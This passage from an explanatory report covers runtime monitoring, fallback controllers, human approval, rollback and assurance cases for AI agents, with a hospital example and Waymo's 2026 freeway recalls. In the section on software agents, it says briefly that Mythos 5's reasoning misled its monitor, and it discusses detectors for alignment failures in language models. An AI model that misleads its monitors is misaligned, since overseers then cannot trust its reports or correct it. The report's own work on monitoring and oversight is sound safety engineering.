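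### A drug batch that stops working

Suppose the invented hospital treats everyone, and a new batch of the drug has no effect. The patients look the same as before, so no monitor of inputs can detect the problem. As the transfers showed, a plain survival figure can also fall while the drug still works. The hospital needs to compare actual survival with the survival that its causal model predicts for the patients it has:

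| | Normal month | Transfers arrive | Drug batch fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe patients | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Predicted survival | 77.5% | 67% | 77.5% |
| Actual survival | 77.5% | 67% | 70% |
| Monitor of inputs | Quiet | Alarm | Quiet |
| Check of outcomes against predictions | Quiet | Quiet | Alarm |

The alarm in the last column comes late. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 77.5% to 70%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital needs outcomes for about 200 patients. That takes ten weeks at 20 patients a week, plus four more if the hospital measures survival after 30 days. By then, about 21 patients will have died who would have lived with a working drug.

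Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay reproduced this blind spot in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026). Their model predicted whether technology workers had sought treatment for a mental-health condition, relying mostly on whether the condition interfered with their work. In a simulation, they gradually halved the strength of the link between interference and treatment without changing the inputs. The share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%, but none of the three kinds of input monitor gave a reliable alarm. A monitor that used outcomes raised an alarm after about ten days when the outcomes were available immediately. When they arrived a month late, it never did, partly because the simulation ended after five weeks.

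Causal knowledge can shorten the wait by showing where to look. If the drug works by clearing an infection and so lowering patients' temperature, a failed batch should show up in temperatures on the second day, long before it shows up in deaths. A laboratory test of each batch would be faster still. To choose what to monitor, Lafrance and colleagues used their simulation to weaken the links behind the model's five most important inputs, one at a time. Only one of these changes made the model unacceptably inaccurate. This result depends on the simulation's causal assumptions, but it takes little effort to obtain before deployment.

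Such an alarm shows that something is wrong but doesn't prove that the drug is the cause, since a faulty ventilator could lower survival just as much. The hospital no longer has untreated patients for comparison, so it would have to investigate.

### Most alarms are false

Suppose something really changes in one hour out of every 1,000. A monitor detects 95% of those hours, but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 hours, this gives

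real alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

Better detection would hardly help, because even if a monitor caught every change, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about half.

A ward with 50 such monitors would get 12 false alarms a day, and staff who find that ten out of 11 alarms are false will soon ignore them. One remedy is to act only when two different monitors agree. If their errors are independent, 90% of the joint alarms will be real, and the pair will still detect 90% of the changes. But errors are often not independent. For example, a new scanner could set off both monitors at once. Another remedy is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. A first alarm might trigger a laboratory test, and only a bad result would stop the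 agent.

### Monitors go out of date

Engineers set a monitor's threshold using earlier data, so a change in ordinary use can cause many false alarms. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) reports that one detector for language models flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili texts. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili samples to its reference data, it flagged 7.6% and caught about as many real failures as before. Even the best detectors in the study missed most cases of some kinds of failure, including insecure code.

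Updating a monitor is dangerous if nobody checks the new data. If the hospital added patients from the failed batch to its reference data, the monitor would treat 70% survival as normal. Adaptive conformal prediction makes a similar adjustment automatically. Its prediction sets widen as coverage returns to 90%, so a dashboard that shows only coverage would look normal even though more patients were dying. The hospital should also track the width of the sets and keep one fixed comparison with the survival rates from the original trial.

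### Handing over to a simpler controller

An alarm is useful only if someone or something can act on it in time. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but untrusted controller normally runs the system while a monitor watches it, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when necessary. According to Crenshaw (2008), Lui Sha described the idea in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers may be able to prove that the simple controller is safe even when they can't prove anything useful about the main one.

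In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex system in which a neural network balances a pole on a rotating arm, with a backup controller ready to take over. Every two milliseconds, the monitor combines the angles and speeds into an instability index, which is zero when the pole is perfectly balanced. The backup can recover the pole while the index is below 1. It takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back only when the index falls below 0.1, which stops the two controllers from constantly swapping. When the researchers gave the pole a strong push, the network drove it towards falling, and the backup stopped it from falling.

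The system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover it, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Nesti and colleagues explain that the monitor should predict the state one step ahead, because a single bad command could push the system beyond recovery before the next check. They left this prediction out to save computing time, since their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and the problem never occurred in their tests.

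For a car approaching a stopped lorry, with full braking as the backup, the latest safe switching distance is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration) + margin

At 20 metres per second, with a one-second delay, a deceleration of 5 m/s² and a five-metre margin, the stopping distance is 20 + 40 + 5 = 65 metres. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 m/s², it rises to 75 metres. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the general point that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers know which states the backup can recover from. The monitor therefore needs its own causal knowledge of what the backup's actions will do in current conditions.

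Zheng and colleagues also describe shielding, an alternative to switching in which a filter blocks or changes individual actions while the main controller stays in charge. They point out that some properties can't be monitored during operation because they depend on hidden states or future events, or take too long to calculate.

The backup must also avoid the fault that disabled the main controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors because copies of the same software can share a fault. At the hospital, the obvious fallback of having doctors follow the standard protocol will not help patients if the protocol uses the same drug from the same failed batch.

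### When stopping isn't safe

A warehouse robot can usually just stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. A plane can't stop in mid-air, and a drone can hover only until its battery runs low. At the hospital, withholding a working drug leads to deaths, so doing nothing is also a treatment decision. In such settings, the fallback has to keep the essential function going in a reduced form, perhaps by flying to the nearest runway or driving slowly to the hard shoulder.

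Designers often name a person as the fallback, but people need time to understand what is happening. If a driver takes five seconds to look up and start braking, a car at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres, more than the 65 metres available in the example above. A person can reasonably take over a decision that can wait several minutes, such as which antibiotic to use next. For anything faster, an automatic fallback has to act first. Hospitals can check their assumptions about how quickly staff respond by timing responses to unannounced test alarms. They should do this regularly, because staff who rarely prescribe without the agent will get out of practice.

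The pole-balancing system hands control back automatically, but this would be a mistake on the ward, because a recovery in survival after doctors take over shows only that the doctors' policy works. Someone should find the cause of the drop in survival and update the safety argument before the agent resumes.

### Software agents

Most software agents can pause safely, so the main task is to catch them before they do something irreversible. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* suggests matching the amount of monitoring to how much harm an action could do, how easily it could be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's design allows, for example in choosing tools or keeping memories. An agent that can transfer money or delete records therefore needs much more monitoring than one that summarises documents.

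The simplest safeguard is to require a person's confirmation before any irreversible action, but this works only if requests are rare. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, 20 of them irreversible. A person who has to approve all 1,000 has less than 30 seconds for each and will probably start approving them without reading. If only the 20 irreversible actions need approval, the same person has 24 minutes for each. Each request should show the actual command, the recipient and the number of records affected, because the agent's description may be wrong, just as Mythos 5's reasoning misled its monitor.

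Partnership on AI recommends checking an agent's actions before they happen, while they happen and across several steps. A check during an action might halt an agent that starts deleting hundreds of records when its task concerns one patient. Checks across steps catch harm that no single step reveals. For example, an agent may have permission to open a list of patients, save a file and email a supplier, but doing all three in a row could leak the list. This monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so developers have good reason to focus it on the actions that matter most.

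Rollback means restoring the state from before a mistake. The system can save a copy of each record before the agent changes it, or release new software to 1% of servers first and bring back the old version if errors rise. Designers can also delay some irreversible actions to leave time to cancel them, for instance by holding every email for ten minutes before sending it. Halting an agent partway through a task can do damage. If it is moving patient records between two databases, some records may end up in neither, so the move should either finish completely or leave everything as it was.

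Rollback can't undo what people have already done with the wrong information. If an agent enters ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it, correcting the record won't reverse the overdose.

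## Building the safety argument and keeping it current

Tests, proofs and monitors each support only part of the claim that an agent is safe to use. An assurance case combines them and has four kinds of parts. A claim is a statement that could turn out false, such as "the agent never orders a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy". Evidence is something an outsider can check, such as a trial report. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and the assumptions are what else must be true for the argument to hold.

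Engineers usually break a main claim into smaller ones until each is small enough for a particular piece of evidence to support. The steps connecting the claims and evidence often contain mistakes that are easy to miss, such as using a lab report from spring to support a claim about autumn.

### A compact case for the ward

Suppose the invented hospital's agent gives the drug to every patient with the infection, unless something in the record rules it out. The main claim is that over a year it causes at most one avoidable death per 100 patients, including any deaths between a change and the hospital's response to it. The operating conditions allow up to 80% of patients to be severe. The case ties each assumption about causes to a test, a proof or a monitor:

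| Assumption about causes | Support | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|
| The drug raises severe patients' survival from 50% to 60% | Test: a randomised trial | The manufacturer changes the drug |
| Each batch works like the one in the trial | Monitor: a lab test of every batch | A batch fails |
| Resistance is too rare to make treating everyone the wrong policy | Monitor: a fortnightly lab sample | 30% of severe infections are resistant |
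| Ward and trial patients differ only in severity, as far as survival is concerned | Monitor: actual survival against predicted survival | The two figures diverge |
| Irrelevant details, such as who wrote the notes, don't affect the agent's orders | Test: 300 varied cases, each with such details altered | The model, prompt or record format changes |
| Orders reach patients only through a program that checks doses and allergies | Proof about the ordering software | Someone adds another route to the pharmacy |

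The hospital then has to show that the parts add up. If the agent orders correctly in all 300 cases, it wrongly withholds the drug from at most about 1% of patients. Suppose the hospital also expects one failed batch and two fully resistant strains a year, and needs two weeks to detect and deal with each. When half the patients are severe, a working drug saves 7.5 patients in 100, and treating everyone during a resistant outbreak costs five:

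drug wrongly withheld = 0.01 × 7.5 ≈ 0.08

failed batch = 2/52 × 7.5 ≈ 0.29

resistant strains = 2 × 2/52 × 5 ≈ 0.38

total ≈ 0.75 avoidable deaths per 100 patients

The claim depends on the batch test. If the hospital relied instead on survival figures, which take about 14 weeks to show a failed batch, that line alone would be 2.0 and the claim would be false.

### Where a reviewer should attack

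A reviewer should first recalculate the total at the edge of the operating conditions. With 80% severe patients, the drug saves nine in 100 and eight are lost in a resistant outbreak, so the total rises to 1.05. The main claim is therefore false under conditions the case allows, even though the evidence is all sound. Cutting the response to resistance from two weeks to one would lower the total to about 0.74.

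For each monitor, the reviewer should ask what it would show if the assumption were false. For example, if the ward starts sending its sickest patients to another hospital, survival could look normal while the drug is failing. The reviewer should also check whether a single event could disable several monitors. If one laboratory tests both the batches and the strains, its closure over Christmas would disable two of them.

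The proof covers the ordering software, but a nurse could bypass that software with a paper form. The reviewer should therefore walk through the pharmacy as well as read the proof.

### Rules for retesting and updates

Pan and colleagues propose listing the triggers for retesting in the safety argument, which they call a "reliability case". One trigger is a change to the documents the system draws on. If an agent can modify itself, they would treat every modification it keeps as a new version that has to qualify again, and have a person confirm the important ones.

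The table above limits the work each trigger creates. After a new prompt, the hospital has to review the claim about the agent's orders again, but not the trial of the drug. The hospital's contract should also require a fixed model version, because a supplier that hosts the model could otherwise change it without telling anyone.

Repeated attempts can make a strict test much weaker. Suppose an unsafe update has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers try ten unsafe variants with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Developers should set the pass mark beforehand, use fresh cases for each attempt and report the attempts that failed.

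### Linking design-time proofs to monitors

People currently do most of this upkeep by hand. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and colleagues that found the process costly and error-prone. The paper proposes linking each claim to the monitor that checks its assumptions. If the monitor detects a violation, or a confidence score falls below a threshold such as 0.95, software marks the claim as reopened. After an update, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then decide which evidence to replace first, based on how critical each claim is and how much work the new evidence would take.

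Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design-time part, and the monitoring and update stages are still proposals. Their software rewrites the relevant part of the argument whenever one verification tool's results change, but engineers still link a second tool's results by hand. They demonstrate the software on an illustrative example, a robot that inspects a nuclear store.

The robot example also shows that such software can't check whether a safety rule achieves its purpose. When radiation passes a first threshold, the robot slows down, partly to limit its exposure, but continues its patrol. At half speed, it would spend twice as long in the same radiation and absorb twice the dose. A proof that the robot always slows down at the threshold could therefore be correct and still support the wrong conclusion that its exposure is limited, and regenerating the argument automatically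 would repeat the mistake.

Other recent work is also mostly at the planning stage. Zheng and colleagues want tests, proofs and monitors to share written assumptions, and want components to report "unknown" when an assumption fails instead of passing on a guess. They list combining the evidence and certifying systems throughout their lives as open research problems. Mirto and colleagues work through medical, industrial and transport examples, but say that these are constructed and aren't empirical evidence. *ScenicProver* combines proofs with test results for a simulated car and drone. No work described here shows a complete safety case staying valid through years of real changes.

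### Waymo's freeway fix

Waymo's freeway service shows how quickly safety evidence can go out of date. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo described these events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing to the US road-safety regulator, and said that the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone.

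Waymo restricted freeway driving and wrote an update to address both causes. It began resuming freeway service on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo released another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that cones marked as closed.

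The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around a rolling police roadblock. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to freeway rides in California in 2026.

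On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, which Rivers says appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes and still had no permanent fix at the end of the month. Waymo reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The other recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then briefly obstructed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says that Waymo finished the update for this second recall on 6 November.

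These events refute the claim that the June update had solved the problem, but they don't overturn Waymo's broader record of fewer injuries on city streets, which leaves out freeways. The "and/or" in the July filing should have worried a reviewer, because the two causes call for different experiments. Testers could put a hazard in the car's lane beside an obvious closure, then try an unusual-looking closure with no hazard nearby. A car that failed only the first test would have a problem with priorities, and one that failed only the second would have a problem with recognition.

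Far too little time also passed after the November update to tell whether it had worked. Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every 4.6 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed 14 days without an incident to show that the update had lowered this rate at all, and about 139 days to show a 90% reduction. This assumes independent incidents and a steady amount of freeway driving, but the three cars on 9 November entered the same closure, so they are closer to one failure than to three.

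Waymo's fix for how its cars respond to school buses may have had a similar problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed, because most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it.

### What leaving the freeways achieves

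Narrowing the operating conditions is a good first response because it removes a danger at once, even if nobody yet understands its cause. The freeway limit is easy to enforce because a car's map shows which roads are freeways. Waymo had similarly tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed a fix for driving onto flooded roads, according to NHTSA. A weather limit is harder to enforce because it depends on knowing where water will collect.

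But the narrower limits don't repair the software. If the cars have trouble recognising closures, they may also have trouble with cones on a city street. The pause also moves some risk elsewhere, because passengers may take a longer route through city traffic or drive themselves.

It also cuts off the driverless freeway trips that Waymo would need as evidence that a new fix works in normal service. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that testing with trained specialists will continue. These tests can show whether the car recognises a closure, but if the specialist takes over early, engineers have to work out what the car would have done alone. California will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and a few weeks without incidents would be weak evidence of that.

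### Confirmation bias

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that they had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

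Defenders reply that engineers would have the same bias without a safety case, and that writing the argument down gives critics a specific argument to challenge. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to reform safety cases rather than abolish them, and suggested calling them "risk cases". A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, requires authors to record doubts about each claim and how they resolved those doubts.

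The reply is persuasive only if someone independent attacks the safety argument and has the power to stop deployment. On the ward, a reviewer could find the error at 80% severity because the hospital had written down its numbers. If the only reader had been the manager who wanted the agent in use by Monday, the error might well have gone uncorrected.

### What standards and laws require

The main standards and rules differ in legal force:

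| Document | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 | A safety case for an autonomous product, with measurements in use that can show a claim is false |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard for road vehicles, published in 2022 | A search for situations in which a car is dangerous although no part has broken |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles, published in 2024 | A safety argument for the AI, covering its data, testing and operation |
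| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on change plans | Final guidance | A description of planned changes to a medical device, how the maker will test them, and their risks |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness, and monitoring after sale |

Once the FDA authorises a change plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. A plan might let the hospital's supplier retrain the agent on data from new patients, provided the retrained agent passes a fixed set of tests. Mirto and colleagues note that the FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives is still a draft.

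The EU's December 2027 date applies to listed uses such as recruitment, and the August 2028 date applies to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed both dates. The Act will let makers plan changes in advance, but other substantial changes will require a new assessment. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation already imposes binding duties to monitor medical devices after sale, as Mirto and colleagues point out. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval law.

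None of these documents requires evidence that an agent reasons causally or contains a causal model. ISO 21448 comes fairly close, because finding out what triggers a car's dangerous behaviour is a causal question. The AI Act requires makers of systems that keep learning after sale to limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs bias its later training data. The hospital's agent could create such a loop by treating everyone. Preventing this would require its makers, but not the agent itself, to reason about causes.
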